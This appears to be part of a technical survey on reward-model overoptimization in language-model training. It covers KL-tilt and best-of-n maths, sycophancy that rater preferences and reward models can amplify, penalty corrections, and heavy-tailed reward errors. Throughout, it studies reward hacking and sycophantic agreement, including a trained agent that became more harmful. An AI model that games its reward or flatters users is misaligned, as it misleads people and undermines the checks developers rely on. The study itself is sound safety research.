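Best-of-n can also make harmful outputs rarer at small n and more common at large n. Shapira and colleagues derive a similar covariance identity for best-of-n. In the example, best-of-3 returns a harmful output only 0.4% of the time, because either all three draws must be harmful or one of them must score 3. But the chance of drawing a 3 grows with n, and from n = 106 harmful outputs are more common than under the base model. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe the same pattern in the average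 true reward, which often rises at first and then falls as n grows.

They also state a theorem that the true reward can change direction at most once as optimization gets stronger. This is not true in general. If one in a million of the harmless outputs in the example scores 5, harmful outputs are more common than they were originally only when β is between about 2.25 and 4.6, and above that they become rarer again. So a developer who has seen one reversal can't assume that the new trend will continue.

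A test under mild optimization (low β) may therefore not predict what happens under strong optimization (high β), because the outputs that determine the result at high β may barely affect the test. In the example, they are one in a thousand base-model outputs, and their scores hardly change the harmful group's average.

### How rater preferences enter the reward

When a reward model learns from human comparisons, the raters' preferences determine which group gets the higher scores. If P is the probability that raters prefer y to y′, solving the Bradley-Terry formula for the rewards gives

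r(y) − r(y′) = log( P / (1 − P) )

The right-hand side is the log-odds of winning. A response that wins 60% of the time gets a reward 0.41 higher than its rival's, and one that wins 99% of the time gets a reward 4.6 higher.

To test whether the reward favors agreement, Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. For a given prompt, their mixed-pair bias statistic, B, is the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response, with both responses drawn from the base model. If the raters' preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model fits them perfectly, B equals the average reward of agreeing responses minus the average reward of correcting ones. Weak optimization then increases sycophancy on that prompt exactly when B is positive.

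Agreeing responses can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward than corrections. Suppose that 90% of them are polite and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are blatant flattery and win only 1% of the time. Raters then prefer agreement in 54% of all comparisons. But B is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.6, or about −0.09, because the rare heavy losses outweigh the many narrow wins.

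The direction of change also reverses here, at a very low β. If all corrections score 0, the polite responses score 0.41 and the flattery scores −4.6. As β increases, the tilt soon removes nearly all of the flattery's weight, so its low score stops mattering. Above β of about 0.1, agreement is more common than under the base model, and at β = 1 its odds are 35% higher. A negative B is therefore only weak evidence that training at ordinary strengths won't increase agreement.

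Shapira and colleagues prove that agreement can have a negative B at any average win rate below 100%. At high win rates, though, this requires extremely lopsided losses. If agreement wins 90% of the time on average, B can be negative only if some agreeing responses lose to some corrections with odds of around 10¹⁹ to one. The distinction therefore matters mainly when raters' preference for agreement is mild.

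Real preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so B can be positive even when the fitted reward favors correction. A further theorem shows that the reward gap is at least B − ε / (δ(1 − δ)) if all true and fitted win probabilities on mixed pairs lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the fitted ones are off by ε on average. With δ = 0.1 and an average error of two percentage points, a B above 0.22 guarantees that the reward favors agreement on average. If all mixed pairs are alike, a B of 0.22 corresponds to a win rate of about 55% for agreement.

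### Do raters actually prefer agreement?

Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023) examined existing human preference data to find out whether raters were responsible for sycophancy. It found that raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities.

A larger analysis complicates this. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how strongly responses in three preference datasets validated the user, and assessed whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more validating response was preferred than the less validating one.

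| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (public votes) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement comes from cases where the user is right, and raters are correct to prefer agreement in those cases. A reward model could still learn from them to reward agreement in general. Results for invalid claims vary so much between datasets that humans don't seem to have a single bias toward flattery. These figures also count wins without measuring how strong the preferences are, so they don't determine the sign of B.

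Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, because a rater who shares the misconception will prefer the response that repeats it. The high figure for Chatbot Arena, whose users vote on answers to their own questions, fits this idea. But the datasets differ in many other ways, and nobody has directly compared labels from prompt writers with labels from other raters.

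Sycophancy can also arise without biased raters. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how DPO can pass sycophantic agreement from a teacher model to the model in training, even when the preference data is neutral. Replacing the raters with an AI judge may not help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model against judges whose instructions emphasized values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 steps, it agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than after training against judges whose instructions played those values down. They had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values increased sycophancy in some cases and reduced it in others.

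### Measurements on reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models trained on human comparisons favor agreeing with the user. They used factual questions where the user either suggested a wrong answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or challenged the model's first answer ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"). For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing responses with a system prompt that told the model to support the user's view, and 64 correcting responses with one that told it to put accuracy first. They then scored all 128 responses with the reward models.

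On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, responses that agreed with the user's mistake had a higher average score than responses that corrected it. The share was similar for three reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

The two system prompts may have changed more than whether the response agreed. Agreeing responses could also be warmer, more confident or of a different length. Shapira and colleagues did not control for these differences, so some of the measured gap could reflect a preference for style.

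Newer reward models may be less sycophantic. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often a reward model that had ranked the right answer first switched to a wrong one when the user suggested it. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, an older DeBERTa model switched 55% of the time, and two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models switched 22% and 24% of the time. But one of those Skywork models switched 51% of the time on a set of grade-school math questions.

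Shapira and colleagues then tested whether the reward gap predicts how optimization changes sycophancy. They split the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-N on each subset, using a different language model from the one that produced the scored responses. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favored agreement and fell on the others. On the full set of prompts, the language model was also more sycophantic after PPO training than before it.

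The agreement with theory is partly built in, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the winning responses. The prediction could still have failed, since the gap came from responses written to order by another model, and since an average says little about the highest scores, which matter most at large N. In this experiment the averages were a good enough guide. (In the controlled question-answering experiment of the previous section, with only one right and one wrong answer per question, a reversal on any single question was impossible.)

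### The smallest penalty that prevents amplification

If a reward increases sycophancy, a developer can subtract a penalty λ from the score of every response that agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues look for the least disruptive correction, meaning the model closest in KL divergence to the tilted model among all models that agree with the user no more often than the base model does.

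Changing relative probabilities within the agreeing group, or within the correcting group, would only add to the KL divergence. The closest model therefore scales each group as a whole until agreement is back at its base-model probability. A constant penalty has exactly this effect, because it multiplies M(agree) by exp(−βλ). Agreement returns to its original level when the result equals M(correct), which gives

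λ = (1/β) log( M(agree) / M(correct) )

If this is negative, optimization is already reducing agreement and the penalty is zero.

In the example with harmful outputs, the formula gives no penalty at β = 2, 0.47 at β = 3 and 0.85 at β = 4. If a developer uses the penalty for β = 3 but trains at β = 4, harmful outputs still rise from 10% to 34%. The right penalty also varies from prompt to prompt. Shapira and colleagues suggest using a single value for all prompts in practice. This keeps average sycophancy from rising, but sycophancy can still rise on some prompts.

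The penalty also leaves the mix within the penalized group unchanged. At β = 3, it brings harmful outputs back to 10%, but 99% of those are now the kind that scores 3. That kind rose from 0.1% of all outputs under the base model to 9.9%. If it is also the most harmful kind, the typical harmful output is now worse than under the base model, even though the total share of harmful outputs is the same.

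A more practical objection is that the penalty needs a reliable detector of agreement and a way to tell when the user is wrong. Agreement can be implicit in how a response frames the question, and optimization will favor whatever the detector misses. With the penalty for β = 3, an agreeing response that escapes detection has about four times the weight it would have if detected. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a language-model grader for inappropriate agreement that matched the majority of human labels on 92% of 299 examples. That accuracy would be good for measurement, but a model in training could learn to produce the kinds of responses the grader gets wrong.

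Nobody has tested the minimal correction end to end, though cruder penalties do reduce sycophancy. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a simple classifier on a reward model's internal activations and subtracted its sycophancy score from the reward. They asked a model for feedback on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. As N increased up to 32, best-of-N sampling made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion with the original reward and less with the penalized reward.

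Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, went further and trained models by reinforcement learning, with an agreement penalty as one of five reward terms. On a separate test in which the user suggests a wrong answer, sycophancy fell by about 16 percentage points in each of five models, for instance from 71.5% to 55.0% in Llama-3.1. When they removed the agreement penalty, their measure of generic agreement rose from 0 to 0.29 while the other measures barely moved, so the penalty had an effect that the other terms did not. But they chose the penalty's weight by experiment, and the improvement came from all five terms together. The main argument for the minimal penalty is that it would keep more of the other benefits of training than a cruder one, but this remains untested.

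## Reward models with normally distributed errors

The groups in the sycophancy examples had only a few possible scores. A reward model learned from human comparisons produces a continuous range of scores, with a different error for each response. The simplest way to describe this is to assume that the true reward and the error are independent and normally distributed, which gives exact formulas for the effects of the tilt.

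### The square-root law

Let the proxy reward have mean 0 and variance σ² under the base model. The tilt multiplies the normal density, which is proportional to exp(−x²/(2σ²)), by exp(βx). Completing the square in the exponent gives

−x²/(2σ²) + βx = −(x − βσ²)²/(2σ²) + β²σ²/2

The result is another normal distribution with the same variance, and its mean is higher by βσ². The constant left over gives the normalizer, Z = exp(β²σ²/2). The KL divergence of a tilted model is β times its average reward minus log Z, so here it is β²σ² − β²σ²/2 = β²σ²/2. Writing the gain βσ² in terms of this divergence gives the square-root law:

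gain in proxy reward = σ √(2 KL)

Quadrupling the KL divergence therefore only doubles the gain.

No other model can gain more with the same KL divergence. As the derivation of the tilted model showed, nothing scores above (1/β) log Z on the penalized objective, so every model satisfies

gain ≤ KL/β + βσ²/2

for every positive β. The right-hand side is smallest at β = √(2 KL)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 KL). Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that the same ceiling applies to any reward with sub-Gaussian tails, meaning that log Z is at most what it would be for a normal distribution.

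*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for any reward distribution, the tilted model's gain is exactly 1/β times the sum of the two KL divergences between the base and tilted models, one in each direction. For normal rewards both divergences are β²σ²/2, which gives the square-root law again. The paper also uses base-model samples to estimate the highest possible gain on two tasks, summarization and safety. Models trained with PPO, DPO or GRPO (a reinforcement learning method that compares each response with others to the same prompt) gained substantially less than this limit at every KL divergence tested.

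### How the gain divides between quality and error

If the proxy is the sum of a true reward with variance s² and an independent error with variance w², then σ² = s² + w². The tilt is a product of one factor for each part, so it acts on them separately. It raises the average true reward by βs² and the average error by βw², in proportion to their variances.

If the true reward has a standard deviation of 1 and the error has a standard deviation of 0.5, then σ² = 1.25, and a KL divergence of 8 nats corresponds to β = 3.58. The average proxy reward rises by 4.47, of which 3.58 is true reward and 0.89 is error. With a perfect proxy, the same 8 nats would raise the true reward by 4, so the errors reduce the possible improvement by only about a tenth.

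The effect on large errors is much greater. An error above 2, or four standard deviations, occurs in about one in 31,600 base-model responses. At 8 nats the average error is 1.79 standard deviations higher, so an error of 2 is only 2.21 standard deviations above average. One in 74 responses then has an error above 2, which is an amplification factor of 427.

In this model the error is independent of the true reward, so badly overrated responses are on average as good as any others, and optimization makes responses with low true reward rarer. Bad outputs become more common only if large errors coincide with some harm. For example, a response might get its inflated score from a fabricated source that the reward model scored as if it were real. Suppose every response with an error above 2 contains a mistake of this kind, which lowers its true reward by 100 points. This reduction doesn't affect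 the proxy, so the tilt stays the same. The last column of the table includes the reduction.

| KL divergence (nats) | True reward gain | Responses with error above 2 | Amplification factor | True reward gain, if each such error costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.003% | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.26 | 0.04% | 12 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 2.53 | 0.31% | 98 | 2.22 |
| 8 | 3.58 | 1.35% | 427 | 2.23 |
| 16 | 5.06 | 7.1% | 2,230 | −2.01 |

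Up to about 6 nats, average quality and the rate of serious mistakes rise together, even when the average accounts for the harm from those mistakes. A developer who tracked only the average would see steady improvement while serious mistakes became more than 200 times as common.

*TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured this combination in agents that use software tools. In one benchmark, a hidden fact makes the requested action harmful in 10% of episodes. Training a Qwen3-8B agent with GRPO raised its completion rate in the safe episodes from 65% to 86%, but also raised the share of risky episodes that ended in harm from 31% to 86%. The reward penalized harm, but harm was so rare that acting without checking still earned more reward on average, so reward error was not the cause. The paper's remedy reverses the sign of the exponential, so that the worst responses in each group get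 the most weight in training. It reduced harm to zero for this agent, and to 28% for another that had started at 34%.

Averaging several reward models makes large errors much rarer but raises average quality only slightly. With four proxies whose errors are independent, the standard deviation of the average error falls from 0.5 to 0.25. At 8 nats, this raises the true reward gain only from 3.58 to 3.88, but the probability of an error above 2 falls to about one in a trillion. That probability holds only if the errors are exactly normal and independent, and reward models built from the same base model often share mistakes. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, as more proxies are averaged, the result approaches the tilt for their common mean, so any error they all share remains.

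The assumption of normality also matters far from the average. At a KL divergence of 8 nats, the tilted model's average proxy reward is four standard deviations above the base model's, and a sample of 10,000 base-model responses would probably contain none that high. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports that common open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts, but a sample of ordinary responses can't confirm that this pattern continues four standard deviations from the average.

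### Why the normal model never predicts a fall

Without the added cost, the true reward in the table rises at every step. For independent normal variables, the average true reward among responses with proxy reward x is

x × s² / (s² + w²)

This increases with x, so any method that selects responses only by their proxy reward raises the average true reward whenever it raises the average proxy reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves this and shows that it also holds approximately when the error is confined to a narrow range.

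For the tilt, the errors don't have to be normal. If they are independent of the true reward, the true reward has its own tilted distribution, with weight exp(β × true reward). Its average grows with β at a rate equal to its variance, so it never falls. This argument requires a finite Z, so it doesn't cover errors with heavy tails. If the errors have light tails and the average true reward falls, the errors and the true reward are not independent. The 100-point reduction in true reward broke independence because it applied to exactly the responses with the largest errors.

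Independence can also fail more gradually. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) considers questions where right answers and wrong answers each have normally distributed scores. If wrong answers have a lower average score but a larger spread, best-of-n accuracy first rises with n and then falls toward zero, because the highest scores eventually come from wrong answers.

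The tilt behaves the same way. Suppose rewards are normally distributed, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for correct answers, and mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5 for wrong ones. The average of exp(β × reward) is exp(β + β²/2) for correct answers and exp(1.125 β²) for wrong ones, so the tilt multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(β − 0.625 β²). Accuracy that starts at 50% rises to 60% at β = 0.8, returns to 50% at β = 1.6, and is below 7% at β = 3.

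### Measured overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues measured such a fall in 2022. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true, or "gold", reward because collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses with this model and trained smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the gold reward.

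The gold reward first rose and then fell. With d = √KL, these formulas fitted the average gain:

- Best-of-n: d (a − b d)
- Reinforcement learning: d (a − b log d)

The coefficients a and b depend on the proxy. The normal model has b = 0 in both formulas and a = √2 s²/σ, or 1.26 in the example above. When b is positive, the best-of-n gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at four times the KL divergence of its peak. The reinforcement learning gain declines more slowly and reaches zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

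Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula has less support near a KL divergence of zero, where its slope is infinite. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they could be optimized further before the gold reward fell. Adding a KL penalty during reinforcement learning did not measurably improve the gold reward at a given KL divergence, and had about the same effect as stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their training settings.

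The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and the gold score for a single prompt can fall and then rise as the number of responses grows. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", one small proxy picked "A sponge" from 10 responses, with a gold score of 0.48. It picked a description of a tornado from 100 responses, with a gold score of −0.34, and an answer about potholes from 30,000 responses, with a gold score of 0.55.

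Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to optimization moving responses away from the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after longer answers stop being better. The proxy's error then grows as optimization continues, whereas in the normal model the error has the same distribution at every level of quality.

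This pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing models against judges of various sizes and rated the stories with a 32-billion-parameter gold model. With one 4-billion-parameter judge, the story-writing model's gold rating peaked at 803 Elo points and fell to 501 by the end of training. Other runs were still close to their peaks when training ended, so the rating does not always fall within a normal training run.

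### How preference data limits the gain

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data improved the gold reward, but they found no rule for it as clean as the one for proxy size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Their model has a large collection of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent normal variables with standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. The developer has M comparisons between pairs of responses and a KL budget of D nats. Whatever proxy the developer fits to the comparisons,

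gain in true reward ≤ σ √(2 min(D, log(1 + 2pM)))

The bound involving D is the square-root law from above. The bound involving M comes from counting the responses that the data covers:

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. They contain no information about any other response, so the expected reward of the others stays at the base model's average.
2. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses suit the prompt. At best, the developer picks the one with the highest true reward.
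3. The highest of m independent normal variables is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean. Allowing for the random number of suitable responses gives the bound.

A simple design comes close to this limit. The developer chooses about √(2M) responses and compares every pair to rank them completely. The developer then picks the highest-ranked response that suits the prompt, as far as the KL budget allows. When D and M are both large, the gain is at least about σ√(2 min(D, log(p√(2M)))), which is within a factor of √2 of the limit. The gain grows at the same rate when the labels are noisy and follow the Bradley-Terry model, although the noise lowers the guaranteed gain for small datasets.

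Extra data therefore raises the limit very slowly. With p = 1, the limit is 3.8 standard deviations for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by 37%. Each additional nat of useful KL budget requires about 2.7 times as many comparisons.

This theory predicts that the true reward levels off once the budget exceeds what the data supports, but doesn't predict a fall. Its ideal proxy is the expected true reward given the comparisons, so responses that the data doesn't cover get an average score, but a real reward model can give them very high scores.

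To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and optimized against each proxy, using either best-of-n or an exact tilt of the sampled responses. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward achieved at any optimization strength.

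With noiseless labels, a linear function of √(log M) explained 97 to 99% of the variation in these peaks. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, it explained about 95 to 96%. Growth proportional to √M or M fitted much worse, explaining 80% and 57% of the variation, respectively, for the smallest proxy with noiseless labels.

The evidence for the square root is weaker. A line in log M fitted almost as well, at 99.0% against 99.2% for the smallest proxy, and slightly better when that proxy had noisy labels. Over the range tested, √(log M) only rises from 2.5 to 3.6, so the two curves have nearly the same shape. For larger proxies with clean labels, the square root did fit better by a statistically significant margin. The experiments therefore show convincingly that the gains from preference data grow about as slowly as a logarithm, but they don't settle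 the exact formula. The language model was also not trained in these experiments. The law fitted even though the gold scores were not exactly normal. For all four prompts examined, low scores extended further from the average than high ones.

### Errors among the highest-scoring responses

The amount of data says nothing about where a proxy's errors are. The theorem behind the earlier results of Zhang and colleagues, for a proxy that shuffles evenly spread true rewards, shows how much each error matters. If g(u) is the true reward of the response with proxy score u, the tilted model's average true reward is

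β / (e^β − 1) × ∫ g(u) e^(βu) du

with the integral running from 0 to 1. In this setting the average is also the win rate against the base model.

Errors in the proxy's highest scores do more harm when the overrated responses are worse. If the proxy reverses the order of the best tenth of responses, the win rate is still 90% under unlimited optimization. If it instead swaps the best 1% of responses with the worst 1% and ranks the other 98% perfectly, its correlation with the true reward is still 0.88. But the win rate peaks at 81% at β = 10.6 (1.4 nats) and then falls to 36% at β = 100 (3.6 nats).

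High-scoring responses are rare under the base model, so a developer might train the reward model on responses from a stronger model. When Zhang and colleagues tried this on health questions, the resulting language model won 22.4% of comparisons with a stronger model, Qwen3-8B. Training the reward model on the base model's own responses instead gave a win rate of 26.8%. They suggest that a reward model trained on another model's text can learn superficial features of that text.

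Their alternative is a rubric, a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria for each prompt. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that a response meets. GPT-4.1 writes an initial rubric and then refines it:

1. Score a pool of responses from strong models with the current rubric.
2. Take the two highest-scoring responses and ask GPT-4.1 what distinguishes them.
3. Add or rewrite criteria to capture that difference, and repeat.

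In one medical example, two responses correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot near the brain, and both scored 18 out of 20. The refined rubric added a criterion for recommending urgent imaging, among other changes, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

The next table shows the results of training Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on health questions. The last two columns show how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on pairs of responses, one from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, with ties counted as errors. The "good" responses came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the diverse set from 16 leading models.

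| Responses used to refine the rubric | Win rate | HealthBench score | Accuracy, stronger responses | Accuracy, weaker responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 0.300 | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| 1 good pair | 22.4% | 0.291 | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| 1 great pair | 26.5% | 0.316 | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| 4 great pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| 4 great and diverse pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 | 47.9% | 69.8% |

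The comparison between rubrics refined with one good pair and with one great pair supports the theorem most directly. Those refined with the great pair were more accurate on strong responses and less accurate on weak ones, and they led to a better model. In longer training runs, models trained on the initial rubrics, or on those refined with a single pair, peaked early and then declined quickly, while models trained on rubrics refined with diverse responses did not decline until late in training.

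However, accuracy on strong responses doesn't fully explain the results, because the best model came from the rubrics with the second-highest accuracy. GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, which could favor the method. The HealthBench scores are a useful check because they rely on criteria from medical experts, and they show a similar trend.

The story-writing experiments by Raychev and colleagues also show that average accuracy is a poor basis for choosing a reward model. On human-written stories, judges trained to reason before giving a verdict agreed with the gold model more often than judges that answered directly. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the direct judges produced the writer with the higher peak gold rating. A different AI judge, comparing stories from two of these settings, preferred the direct judges' writers in only 42 of 80 cases, so those writers'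 advantage may partly reflect the gold model's particular preferences.

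## Reward errors with heavy tails

Stronger optimization always raises the average true reward if the reward errors are normally distributed and independent of the true reward. Errors with a heavier upper tail can account for nearly all of the increase in measured reward, even if they are also independent of the true reward.

### The critical tilt strength

The exponential distribution is the borderline case. Suppose a base-model response has a proxy reward above x with probability e^(−x), so the density of the reward is also e^(−x). The tilt multiplies this density by e^(βx), making it proportional to e^(−(1−β)x). The tilted reward is still exponential, but its mean is 1/(1−β) instead of 1, and it exceeds x with probability e^(−(1−β)x).

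| β | Average reward | Probability of a reward above 20 | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0000002% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.005% | 0.31 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1.8% | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 13.5% | 6.7 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 82% | 94 |

At β = 0.9, the probability of a reward above 20 has risen from about two in a billion to 13.5%, an amplification factor of 66 million. At β = 1, the tilted density no longer declines as the reward increases, so it cannot be normalized and the tilted model does not exist. The value of β at which this happens, called the critical tilt strength, is 1 for this reward, infinite for a normal reward and zero for a heavy-tailed one.

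A developer gets little warning when approaching the critical value. Raising β from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the penalty coefficient by only 9%, from 1.11 to 1.01, but increases the average reward tenfold.

A rough comparison of the gain in reward with the KL penalty explains the critical value. Let p(x) be the base-model probability of a reward above x. Moving a small probability q onto responses with rewards near x raises the average reward by about qx. It also adds roughly q log(1/p(x)) to the KL divergence, and the penalty is that amount divided by β.

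- For a normal reward, log(1/p(x)) grows like x², so the penalty eventually exceeds the gain at any β.
- For the exponential reward, log(1/p(x)) equals x. The gain is qx and the penalty is qx/β, so the move pays as soon as β is above 1.
- For a heavy-tailed reward, log(1/p(x)) grows more slowly than any multiple of x, so at any β the move pays if x is large enough.

Suppose the proxy is the sum of a normal true reward with standard deviation 1 and an independent exponential error. At β = 0.9, the average true reward rises by 0.9 and the average error by 9. The gain in true reward equals β, so it stays below 1 because the tilted model exists only when β is below 1.

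### High reward at almost no KL divergence

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, a model can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. For example, suppose the reward follows a power law and exceeds t with probability 1/t² for every t above 1, so its average is 2. Rewards above 10,000 then have a probability of one in 100 million, and their average is 20,000.

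A new model could raise the probability of this set to 0.0005 by multiplying the probability of every response in it by the same factor and scaling all other probabilities down slightly. The average reward would rise from 2 to 12. The KL divergence would be the same as for a choice between two outcomes, d(0.0005, 0.00000001), or 0.0049 nats. With an exponential reward, the same KL divergence could raise the average by only about 0.1.

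Higher thresholds make the same gain even cheaper:

| Threshold t | Base probability above t | New probability above t | Rise in average reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 9.9 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 0.5% | 10.0 | 0.038 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.05% | 10.0 | 0.0049 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.0005% | 10.0 | 0.00007 |

Larger gains also require very little KL divergence. Moving a probability of 0.000005 above a threshold of 100 million raises the average by 1,000 and adds only about 0.0001 nats.

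The true reward barely changes in such a model. By a second theorem, a small KL divergence can change the average of a light-tailed quantity only slightly. If the true reward is normal with standard deviation 1, a divergence of 0.0049 nats can change its average by at most 0.1, in either direction. So the proxy reward rises by 10 while the true reward stays about the same. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means that optimization makes the model essentially no better than the base model. Neither theorem requires the errors to be independent of the true reward.

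Such a model would also be hard to tell apart from the base model. At the 10,000 threshold, only one response in 2,000 is unusual, so a sample of 1,000 responses has a 61% chance of containing no unusual ones.

Kwa and colleagues find the same problem in a simpler kind of optimization that doesn't use KL divergence. It accepts only responses with a proxy reward above a threshold. They prove that if the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of accepted responses approaches the base model's average as the threshold goes to infinity. A very high score then almost always comes from a huge error on an ordinary response. For example, if a power-law error like the one above is added to a normal true reward with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, responses that score above 10, about the top 1%, have an average true reward of 0.21. For those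 above 100, about the top 0.01%, the average is 0.02. The average true reward under best-of-n can decline in the same way when errors are heavy-tailed.

### What light tails guarantee

Kwa and colleagues also prove that the tilted model's average true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty goes to zero, if the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed and the true reward has no upper limit. This result requires a tilted model to exist at every β, but the exponential error above is light-tailed and still has a critical tilt strength of 1. The theorem therefore holds only for errors whose tails are lighter than every exponential, such as normal errors.

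Independence is the more doubtful assumption, and the result can fail under natural weaker versions of it. In one of the paper's examples, the true reward is normal with standard deviation 1. The proxy equals the true reward when that reward is below −1 or above 1. Between those values, the proxy adds a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The proxy is therefore correct on average at every level of true reward, and all its errors are light-tailed. Yet the highest scores come almost entirely from responses whose true reward is between −1 and 1. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the average true reward as 0, but a direct calculation gives 1. In either case, optimization can't raise the average true reward above 1, whereas with a perfect proxy it would rise without limit.

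Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the goal and the error are independent. They report that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both are light-tailed, but they find an example of overoptimization with a heavy-tailed error. An earlier paper, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), finds a similar difference in the correlation between proxy and goal. As the proxy rises, this correlation falls to zero very slowly with normal errors but can become negative with power-law errors. Light-tailed errors can still be unsafe when they depend on quality. In the earlier example, correct and wrong answers both had normal scores, yet strong optimization made most answers wrong.

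Kwa and colleagues say that dependence between reward error and true utility probably explains the falling curves that Gao and colleagues measured, because the reward models Kwa's group tested appeared light-tailed.

### Bounded rewards and real training

A real language model's rewards always have a maximum, so its critical tilt strength is infinite, but this offers little protection if the maximum is very high. Suppose every power-law reward above 10,000 is lowered to 10,000. At β = 0.001, only 0.03% of the tilted model's responses score above 5,000. The share is about 4% at β = 0.0015 and 84% at β = 0.002. If these scores are errors added to an independent true reward with standard deviation 1, the average true reward has risen by only 0.002 at β = 0.002.

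In general, the switch happens near β = 2 log(R)/R, where R is the ceiling. This gives β = 0.0018 for a ceiling of 10,000 and about 0.09 for a ceiling of 100. A developer can therefore postpone the problem by clipping rewards at a moderate level, as researchers often do when they train agents on Atari games. Kwa and colleagues note that clipping has a drawback when the true reward is heavy-tailed. A stock-trading agent with clipped profits would get the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

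A stronger objection is that training may not find these models, even though they exist. In the power-law example, a training run that samples a million responses has only a 1% chance of sampling one with a reward above 10,000, and it can't directly reinforce a response it never samples. Kwa and colleagues accept this point. They think that with a fixed penalty coefficient, the reward and the KL divergence are more likely to both grow large, which could still allow quality to improve.

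They are more pessimistic about training with a fixed KL budget. In their informal argument, the model can adjust the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits errors, and how large those errors are. Larger errors are rarer under the base model, so exploiting them uses more of the budget, and the model must either exploit errors less often or give up some quality. Once most of the reward comes from errors, giving up quality reduces the total reward by less. They present this pessimistic outcome as likely, not proven.

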